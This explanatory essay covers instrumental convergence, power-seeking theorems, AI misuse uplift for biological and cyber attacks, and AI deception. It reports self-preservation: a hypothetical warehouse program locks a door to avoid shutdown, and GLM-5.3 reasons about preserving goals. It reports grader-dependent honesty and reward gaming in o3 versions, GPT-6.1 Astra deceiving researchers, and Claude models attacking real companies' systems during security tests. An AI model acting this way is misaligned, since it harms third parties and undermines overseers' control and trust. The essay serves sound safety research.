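At a minimum, instrumental convergence requires a goal, a model of the effects of actions, and some means of acting. A system can have all three with very little intelligence, as a hypothetical example shows. A program runs a warehouse and scores one point for each package it ships. It has a fixed model of the building and does not learn. At noon it has eight hours left and ships 100 packages per hour. Its model gives a 50% chance that a technician will now enter the server room and switch it off for the day. The program controls the door locks, and locking the server room would reduce the chance of shutdown to 10% but mean shipping 10 fewer packages. Locking the door therefore raises its expected score for the rest of the day from 400 to about 710.

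If p is the chance of shutdown and c is the cost of the action, the expected score is

$$800\,(1-p) - c$$

The program compares the two options and chooses the one with the higher score. The table also shows what happens if the program's designers change the model or the scoring.

| | Expected score, door open | Expected score, door locked | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 400 | 710 | Lock |
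| The model leaves out the technician | 800 | 790 | Leave open |
| The program also scores 100 points for each hour it is off | 800 | 790 | Leave open |

The program locks the door without fearing death or being told to survive. It would do so even if the lock reduced the chance of shutdown by only two percentage points, because it would gain an expected 16 packages and lose 10. If it couldn't control the locks, it would have the same reason to avoid shutdown but no way to act on it.

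The technician finds the door locked, walks to the basement and cuts the power at the circuit breaker. The program's fixed model doesn't include the breaker, so the program still predicted 710 packages when it was about to ship none. Because it can't learn, it will lock the same door tomorrow and fail in the same way. A program might also secure the basement if it could learn from one failure, or if it never learned but its developers had included the breaker in its model, so the model's coverage matters as much as learning speed.

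### What the power-seeking theorems prove

With different numbers, the warehouse program would have chosen differently, so the example doesn't show how common such incentives are. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied that question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a value. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

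Suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of four states. One action leads to shutdown, and the other lets it choose among three rooms. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, or 75%, an agent that cares about the long run does best to avoid shutdown. With 999 rooms instead of three, the figure is 99.9%.

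The theorems generalize this counting argument. If one action leads to a copy of everything the other offers, and possibly more, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the first action as favor the second. Turner and colleagues define power as the average ability to collect reward across many reward functions. When the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, a state with a free choice between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, and a state with a free choice among ten has a power of 10/11.

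An agent therefore doesn't need a humanlike survival instinct to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid an immediate death, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score. But the theorems don't show that a machine would take power from people. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. They add that designers try to choose good reward functions, so what holds for most possible reward functions may not hold for the ones people will use.

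Efficiency-based skeptics have another reason to be cautious about the theorems. An optimal policy already specifies the best action for every state, including any state a technician could bring about, so the problem of the circuit breaker never arises. The theorems therefore describe what a perfectly prepared system would have reason to do, and the skeptics doubt that developers can prepare a system so well.

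Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that this broader result covers decision-makers that someone could redirect from one goal to another. It also notes Turner's warning that reward is not what trained policies optimize. Neither point shows how well a trained system would cope with resistance.

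### Useful to have or worth pursuing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom's thesis overlooks the difference between what is useful to have and what is rational to pursue. For example, a billion dollars would help most people reach their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes a lot of time and usually fails.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and calculates how likely it is to choose each option. Between any two options, the agent is equally likely to choose either. When there are more options or several stages, it is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or lead to further choices.

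The case for preserving desires is the easiest to follow. Suppose the agent will later choose between prizes A and B, and changing its desires now would make it certain to take A. If it keeps its desires, it can take whichever prize it prefers. There are three possible outcomes: A with changed desires, A with the old ones, and B with the old ones. If each is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, there is a two-thirds chance that keeping its desires is the better choice.

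Gallow shows that a preference for further choices can conflict with self-preservation. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which leads to the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires will probably play, because more of its possible plans begin with playing.

Gallow also objects that formal models, including Turner's, often leave out the possibility that an agent cares about its actions as well as their results. A machine that wants to calculate pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to dismantle humanity. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is milder, finding at least an element of truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals but suspecting that it may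 not help much with prediction.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also argues that a case for catastrophe has to show that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of seeking permanent control of the world. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control of the world. An AI system can likewise have a wrong goal without threatening humanity, for example if it places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

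In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad also describes a "wise fool problem": arguments for catastrophe often assume a machine wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so. As evidence that real systems understand such reasons, the 2026 paper describes asking GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up a cure for cancer. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

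A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act, and tests of what models do with real tools are more informative. This argument is also awkward for an efficiency-based skeptic to use. Thorstad expects capable systems with very broad training to carry their goals into new situations fairly well, but someone who thinks that stored skill breaks down in new situations has no obvious reason to expect stored good behavior to hold up there.

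### Carlsmith's conditions and the problem of resistance

In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a case for catastrophe that doesn't require superintelligence or fast learning. It concerns systems that meet three conditions:

- *Advanced capability.* The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion or military strategy.
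- *Agentic planning.* It makes and carries out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Its model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

The warehouse program meets the second condition and a small part of the third, but not the first, because shipping packages doesn't give anyone much power. A system could meet all three through efficient learning or through very broad training, so Müller and Cannon's objection about two kinds of intelligence doesn't apply.

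In Thorstad's summary of the rest of the argument, Carlsmith claims that by 2070 people will be able to build such systems and will have strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith also claims that systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems that merely look attractive to use. The last steps are that some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power, and that the loss will be a catastrophe.

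An efficiency-based skeptic can accept everything up to the claim that some systems will seek power. To go from seeking power to taking all of it, a system must win against people who are trying to stop it. A system needs only a goal, a model and some means to have a harmful incentive, as the warehouse example shows, but to act on that incentive successfully, it needs a model that stays accurate while people change the conditions. The theorems assume such a model, and Carlsmith's third condition requires a reasonably accurate one, but neither shows how a system that learns slowly would keep its model up to date.

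This answer is weaker if nobody resists in time. The warehouse program keeps running until someone thinks to switch off the breaker, and a system could do lasting harm before then if its operators noticed late or depended on it too heavily to cut the power.

A system's ability also affects its incentive. Bostrom acknowledges that agents without cheap technology, or with equally powerful rivals, may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources. A system that accurately predicts defeat has no reason to start a fight that would lower its score. The warehouse program locks the door only because its model is wrong, and the attempt alerts the technician on the first day. A system whose model included the breaker would leave the door open until it could also secure the basement, so its operators might get no warning from a failed attempt. This is one reason Byrnes and others worry more about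 systems that learn well.

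## Whether expertise alone helps people misuse AI for weapons and cyberattacks

The warehouse program failed because its model left out a circuit breaker, but someone who wanted it to keep running could have guarded the breaker. When an AI system is misused, it has a person helping it in this way from the start. That person chooses the goal, decides which parts of the work to give the system, judges the results and changes the plan when something goes wrong, so the system needs only the expertise that the person lacks.

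If this argument is right, the skeptics' reasons for expecting AI to stay under control do little to show that people won't misuse it. A fixed program with no goals of its own can still explain a laboratory method or write malicious code, and a criminal would probably prefer a tool that follows instructions. Some critics of AI hype accept this. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus doubts that Mythos is AGI but writes that "AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm".

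An older case shows that even a very narrow program can serve both good and bad purposes. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with their company's drug-design software, which normally avoided toxic molecules. When they made it search for toxic molecules instead, it proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including some known chemical weapons. The program had almost no intelligence by Chollet's standard, but changing its goal was enough to make it dangerous. However, it produced only a list of predictions. Urbina and colleagues made none of the molecules, and a criminal with the list would still have had to make one.

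### What else an attacker needs

Skeptics about misuse reply that expertise is rarely the only thing a would-be attacker lacks. A biological or chemical weapon also takes materials that are hard to get and manual skills that people usually learn from a teacher. The attacker must also want to kill large numbers of strangers. Very few people do, and a system that answers questions doesn't make anyone want to.

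A simple model shows how much protection these bottlenecks offer. Suppose N people attempt an attack, and k, m and h are the chances that one of them gets a workable plan, gets the materials and has the hands-on skill. If these chances are independent, the expected number of successful attacks is

$$S = N \, k \, m \, h$$

The numbers in the table are invented.

| | People who try | Workable plan | Materials | Hands-on skill | Expected successes |
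|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1 |
| AI gives everyone a workable plan | 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| AI also improves hands-on skill | 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 7% | 7 |
| Twice as many people try | 2,000 | 100% | 10% | 7% | 14 |

In the second row, everyone has a workable plan and 995 people out of 1,000 still fail, which supports the skeptics. But successful attacks are still five times as common as they are without AI, because a bottleneck that AI doesn't affect reduces successes by the same proportion in both cases. The four extra successes would matter a great deal if each could kill thousands of people. The last row allows for the possibility that intent depends partly on expertise, since some people who would like to cause harm may not try because they expect to fail.

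The size of the increase depends on what people can find without AI. If 80% could already get a workable plan from libraries and websites, a perfect adviser would raise the number who succeed by only a quarter. A good experiment therefore has to compare people who use AI with people who have only the internet.

Cyberattacks require few materials beyond a computer, and software can carry out many of the steps, so expertise accounts for more of the difficulty than it does for biological weapons. The skeptics' reply is therefore much weaker for cyberattacks.

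### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use.

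Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally stop dangerous requests. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus).

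| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. In the first row, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI, so the result doesn't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant about 12% of people finishing with AI, compared with 6.6% without it.

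Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached 21 of them. The trial is good evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn novices into competent virologists, but it is compatible with a modest benefit.

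Of the factors in the invented table, the trial measured planning and hands-on skill together. It did not measure intent. It also left out most of the difficulty with materials, because participants chose from an inventory and did not have to set up a laboratory. They practiced the steps as separate tasks and did not have to combine them into one project. A real attacker working alone would therefore face further obstacles, though the trial can't show whether AI would help with them.

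### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure practical knowledge of laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialties, while OpenAI's model o3 scored about 44%. Participants with AI access in the trial could use o3, but they completed the central tasks no more often than those without AI.

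This is partly because the test covers only part of what biological misuse requires. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as measuring risk-relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish, and notes that it excludes explicitly hazardous material. Many of the test's questions also require images, and some developers report results only for the text questions.

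An expert who writes a test question has already done some of the novice's work by noticing which details matter and describing them in the right technical terms. A novice looking at a dish of dying cells may not know what to mention, or may not realize that the cells are dying. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can also spot a bad answer and ask a better follow-up question. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but were about as likely to request the correct ones.

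Some laboratory skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. The participants may not have used the models well, as 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more heavily were no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough. Finally, one mistake can ruin a long procedure, whereas on a test it loses only the mark for that question.

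These results weaken the simplest form of the misuse argument, which assumes that the person can supply whatever judgment the system lacks. A complete novice has the most to gain from an expert adviser but is the least able to evaluate the advice, while a trained virologist can evaluate it but needs it less. People in between, such as a scientist moving into a neighboring field or a team that lacks one specialist, may therefore benefit most. The trial did not include such people.

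### From mid-2025 to late 2026

The participants mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks of the trial. Developers have since released several generations of more capable models, so the trial is now better evidence about novices than about AI. Better training can remove mistakes such as wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology already make far fewer of them. People may also have become better at using AI. But a better model doesn't improve anyone's manual skill or make restricted materials easier to buy, and *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that even the best models are still weak at visual perception. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

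More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's assessments of its own models. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains the two thresholds Anthropic uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy known weapons. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it to replace the extremely specialized expertise needed for a novel weapon.

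The two thresholds roughly match the distinction between crystallized expertise and fluid intelligence. Known weapons are documented, so stored knowledge could be enough to reach CB-1, whereas CB-2 involves new weapons, which require ideas that no text contains. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. In November, it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

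The first judgment is more pessimistic than the trial's results, but the two are consistent because Opus 5.5 is over a year newer than most of the models the novices used. A company choosing safeguards also has good reason to assume a model is dangerous when the evidence is unclear.

The evidence for the second judgment includes an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's findings. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Opus 5.5. On the virus problem, 13 of the 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching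 the literature and at computational analysis, but it overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work.

This pattern fits the skeptics' description of a system with extensive stored knowledge and poor judgment on unfamiliar problems. It is also a problem for the misuse argument, because the human teams did not make up for the poor judgment, at least not in 16 hours. But graders and participants only estimated the time savings, and the exercise had no group working without AI, so it is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

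A model below the higher threshold can still be dangerous. Anthropic concluded in its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The review of Mythos 5.1 agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2 but criticizes the method. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons, and the review found no sign that Anthropic had asked an outside organization to check the result. Mowshowitz likewise accepts the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but isn't convinced that this approach would detect a sudden improvement in advance. The skeptics' argument has the same weakness as the tests, because it assumes that the models will continue to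 lack judgment.

Safeguards can also keep the public from using some of a model's capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organizations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Such safeguards reduce how much a model helps people misuse it without reducing its expertise, so they can help whichever side is right about intelligence.

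### Breaking into software

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same family, and said its hacking skills were too dangerous for general release. The company gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

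Critics suspected that Mythos' cyber capabilities were exaggerated, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It distinguishes two steps an attacker must complete, finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow.

The improvement in exploits was clear. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months (plausibly 3 to 13) ahead of the trend since early 2025.

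Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws was harder to assess. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

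Stored expertise seems to explain much of what the model found. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers but said it had not discovered entirely new classes of flaw. By Chollet's formula, finding familiar kinds of flaw in unfamiliar code would have only moderate generalization difficulty. Exploits are harder to classify. Two companies reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which is closer to reasoning with existing pieces, the kind Chollet considers more demanding.

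A victim loses the same data whether the attack was original or routine, but the distinction matters for defense. If a model mostly finds familiar kinds of flaw, a company can run it on its own software first and repair what it finds. Project Glasswing gave some defenders a head start to do this. Epoch AI concludes that if such models became widely available, software developers would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. AI developers can't count on removing the skill from their models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after Moonshot AI removed security material.

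The skeptics' claim about changing conditions is more relevant when somebody is defending the network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on simulated multi-step attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from its predecessors. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model did even once. But Quinn reports that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

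A human attacker can make up for some of this weakness by rehearsing with the model in private and taking over when defenders respond. A weakness that would defeat an AI system working alone might therefore only slow down a skilled criminal using that system.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some results in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, are harder to attribute to stored expertise because nobody had published the weaknesses for a model to learn. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two such results from July. Using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

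*Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it works. The AES result is harder to check because it is only a subtle improvement in speed. Software can check a formal proof of such a result, but experts often still have to confirm that the theorem is worded correctly.

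Just over four months later, on December 2, 2026, three US agencies said that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the National Security Agency also urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

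In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses, which are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the official US post-quantum standards. They are withholding their methods and have moved up the date for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

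Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described the discovery as new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. But nobody has publicly named the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government has said whether the discovery breaks the algorithms completely or only weakens the assumptions behind them.

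Like the mathematical proofs of 2026, these findings required more than recall, but they don't show efficient learning. Because the methods are secret, outsiders can't tell how much of the work the researchers did themselves.

In cryptography, novelty does increase the danger, because defenders can prepare for known attacks by reading the same literature as attackers, but they can't read about an attack that only its discoverers know. A company can fix an ordinary software flaw with an update, but a serious weakness in an algorithm's mathematics might affect every system that uses it, and replacing an algorithm can take years. Britain's deadline for replacing algorithms in its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030.

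For now, though, more original work seems less useful to an ordinary criminal than routine work. Whitehouse regards the cryptographic discovery as a matter of national security and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. Exploiting a familiar flaw in an office's software takes no new mathematics, and many more people could do it. An AI system that does more original work is therefore not necessarily more dangerous.

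### The Binance theft

The biggest computer crime of the fall may have involved very little AI. On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* summarizes Binance's account of the operation, which began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, then stole the money through a third engineer's computer.

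Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that nearly every step was traditional. The hackers relied on a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused login details and an overly broad permission, none of which, he said, required an AI model.

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, emphasized instead that AI is "just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts also believe North Korean hackers use AI to research their targets and deceive people.

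Segal and Zhao could both be right, because a step that doesn't require AI may still be quicker or cheaper with it. A fake recruiter can write a convincing message unaided, but a model could help write a hundred of them. No public evidence so far shows how much the hackers gained this way. They had months to prepare and already knew their trade, so they probably needed expert advice far less than a beginner would. The theft is therefore poor evidence of high misuse uplift, and it is no evidence that uplift will stay low for less skilled criminals. In August, a group including OpenAI and Anthropic had predicted that attacks using AI would become more frequent and more complicated, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

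Segal made one exception. On October 20, the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI," he said. "It is that the victim did." The tool probably helped them because it had access to Binance's systems, rather than because of its expertise or any ability to solve new problems. Companies can reduce this risk by limiting what their AI tools can access. The skeptics' theory gives no reason to skip this precaution, since even a fully obedient tool can be controlled by the wrong person.

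## Deception and unauthorized action by AI systems

In 2026, several AI systems broke into real companies' computers although nobody wanted them to, and OpenAI shelved a model that had reportedly tried to deceive the company's researchers. These incidents differ from misuse, which starts with a person who wants to cause harm, and they are relevant to the claim that skilled systems without intelligence remain tools.

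Intentions are hard to find in a computer program, so it is more useful to define deception by its function. Behavior is deceptive if it produces false beliefs and some process, such as evolution, training or planning, favors it for that reason. This definition answers a skeptic who doubts that an AI system can deceive anyone because lying seems to require an intention and some idea of what another person believes. It covers a harmless fly that evolved to look like a wasp, since birds that mistake it for a wasp leave it alone. It excludes a stopped clock, which misleads people but isn't kept stopped by any process that favors the mistake.

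One test for doubtful cases is whether the behavior would still benefit the system if it fooled no one. A wrong date from a language model is usually an error, but it is deception if training rewarded the model for confident wrong answers because the people scoring the answers believed them.

### Digital organisms and a board game

Deception in this sense doesn't need efficient learning. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman and colleagues collected stories from researchers whose simulated evolution had surprised them. In one, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with random mutations, from evolving to replicate faster. His system measured each new mutant's replication speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

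Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating in the test environment, so they appeared dormant there but multiplied quickly everywhere else. Ofria changed the test, and they evolved another way past it. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent while the organisms were running.

The organisms misled Ofria about how fast they replicated, and they survived because of it. No single organism learned anything. The behavior evolved through trial and error over an enormous number of mutations, which is an extremely inefficient form of learning.

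CICERO, a program Meta announced in 2022, used language to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Meta trained it on tens of thousands of human games, and in 40 online games it scored in the top 10% of people who had played more than once. Meta tried to keep its messages honest by tying them to the moves it planned to make.

CICERO, an AI system that plays Diplomacy, broke promises to other players. Some of these broken promises were probably not deceptive, because CICERO recalculated its plans every turn and could drop a plan it had described accurately a turn earlier. But in a 2023 survey of AI deception, Peter Park and colleagues described a game in which CICERO first agreed with Germany to move against England, then offered England its protection. A change of plan can't easily explain that order of events. Chollet's formula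 for intelligence would give CICERO a very low score, because it had learned from far more games than any human player and could only play Diplomacy.

### Learning to please the grader

Current models get much of their skill as agents from reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores their actions. A model can score well by doing what its developers intend, or by predicting what the grader will reward and doing that. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, both approaches lead to the same behavior, so developers can't distinguish them with an ordinary test.

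In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents for one copy implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and those for the other implied the reverse.

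The researchers put both copies in a situation where a model has to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task. If p₁ is how often the first copy breaks the promise and p₂ is how often the second does, one way to compare them is the ratio of the odds:

$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}$$

| | Breaks the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
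|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The later version's honesty depended more on the grader. When it believed that the grader valued honesty, it kept its promise more often than the earlier version did. A developer who tested such a model under a grader that appeared to value honesty would get an excellent result but learn little about how the model would behave under a different grader.

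The same tendency appeared in trivial matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference as training continued, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test. In another experiment, training a different OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

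These experiments are limited because the versions of o3 lacked the safety training that a finished product gets, and the tests mostly involved programming. Reward-seeking also differs from deception. In the promise test, the supposed reward was for completing the task, and the supervisor's false belief was a side effect. But if a grader gives high scores to work that only looks correct, training favors fooling the grader, and the functional definition of deception applies. This process does not require a model to learn from few examples.

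Models' beliefs about their own training make their behavior harder to interpret. OpenAI gives the example of a model that recognizes a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following dangerous instructions. By the end of a training run focused on capabilities, models' written reasoning had become so elaborate that researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

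In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasons without prompting about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals its reasoning attributed to its developers. This is an example of the goal preservation that instrumental convergence predicts, though a mild one, since the behavior was rare and the goals were apparently good. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model that behaved well in training only to keep a bad goal would be deceiving its developers in the functional sense, much as Ofria's organisms did.

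OpenAI's own testers found problems in GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. The model was due in October and was meant to do more complex work with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

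News reports about an unreleased model are weaker evidence than a published experiment. But OpenAI dropped a planned product because of the results, so it presumably took them seriously. A skeptic can fairly point out that the tests worked and that people stopped the model before the public could use it.

### The break-ins during security tests

The most detailed evidence about unauthorized action comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It covers seven test runs in which four Claude models attacked real computer systems. Each run was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret information. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in the tests, which a partner company had built, gave them access. As is normal in such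 tests, the models ran without the safeguards that come with the released versions.

| Model | What it did to real systems | How its written reasoning described them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | A simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | A sealed copy of the internet, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
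| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; in one run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on July 30 and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said it believed.

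Mythos 5 initially had good reason to believe it was in a simulated network, because the exercise did begin in one. Once online, it spent hours trying to register an email account, looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and published its software in the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Little of this resembles a normal exercise. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but it almost never did so while pursuing its task.

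Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after the model had settled on its plan, it said yes nearly 90% of the time. By the time it published the malicious software, it almost never said yes, although the evidence that it was affecting real systems had grown stronger.

Another experiment replayed the moment when the model committed to the plan. When the researchers added signs that the system was real, the model wrote in 88% of replays that it might be real, up from 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before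 the next action, but 40% of the time if three turns earlier.

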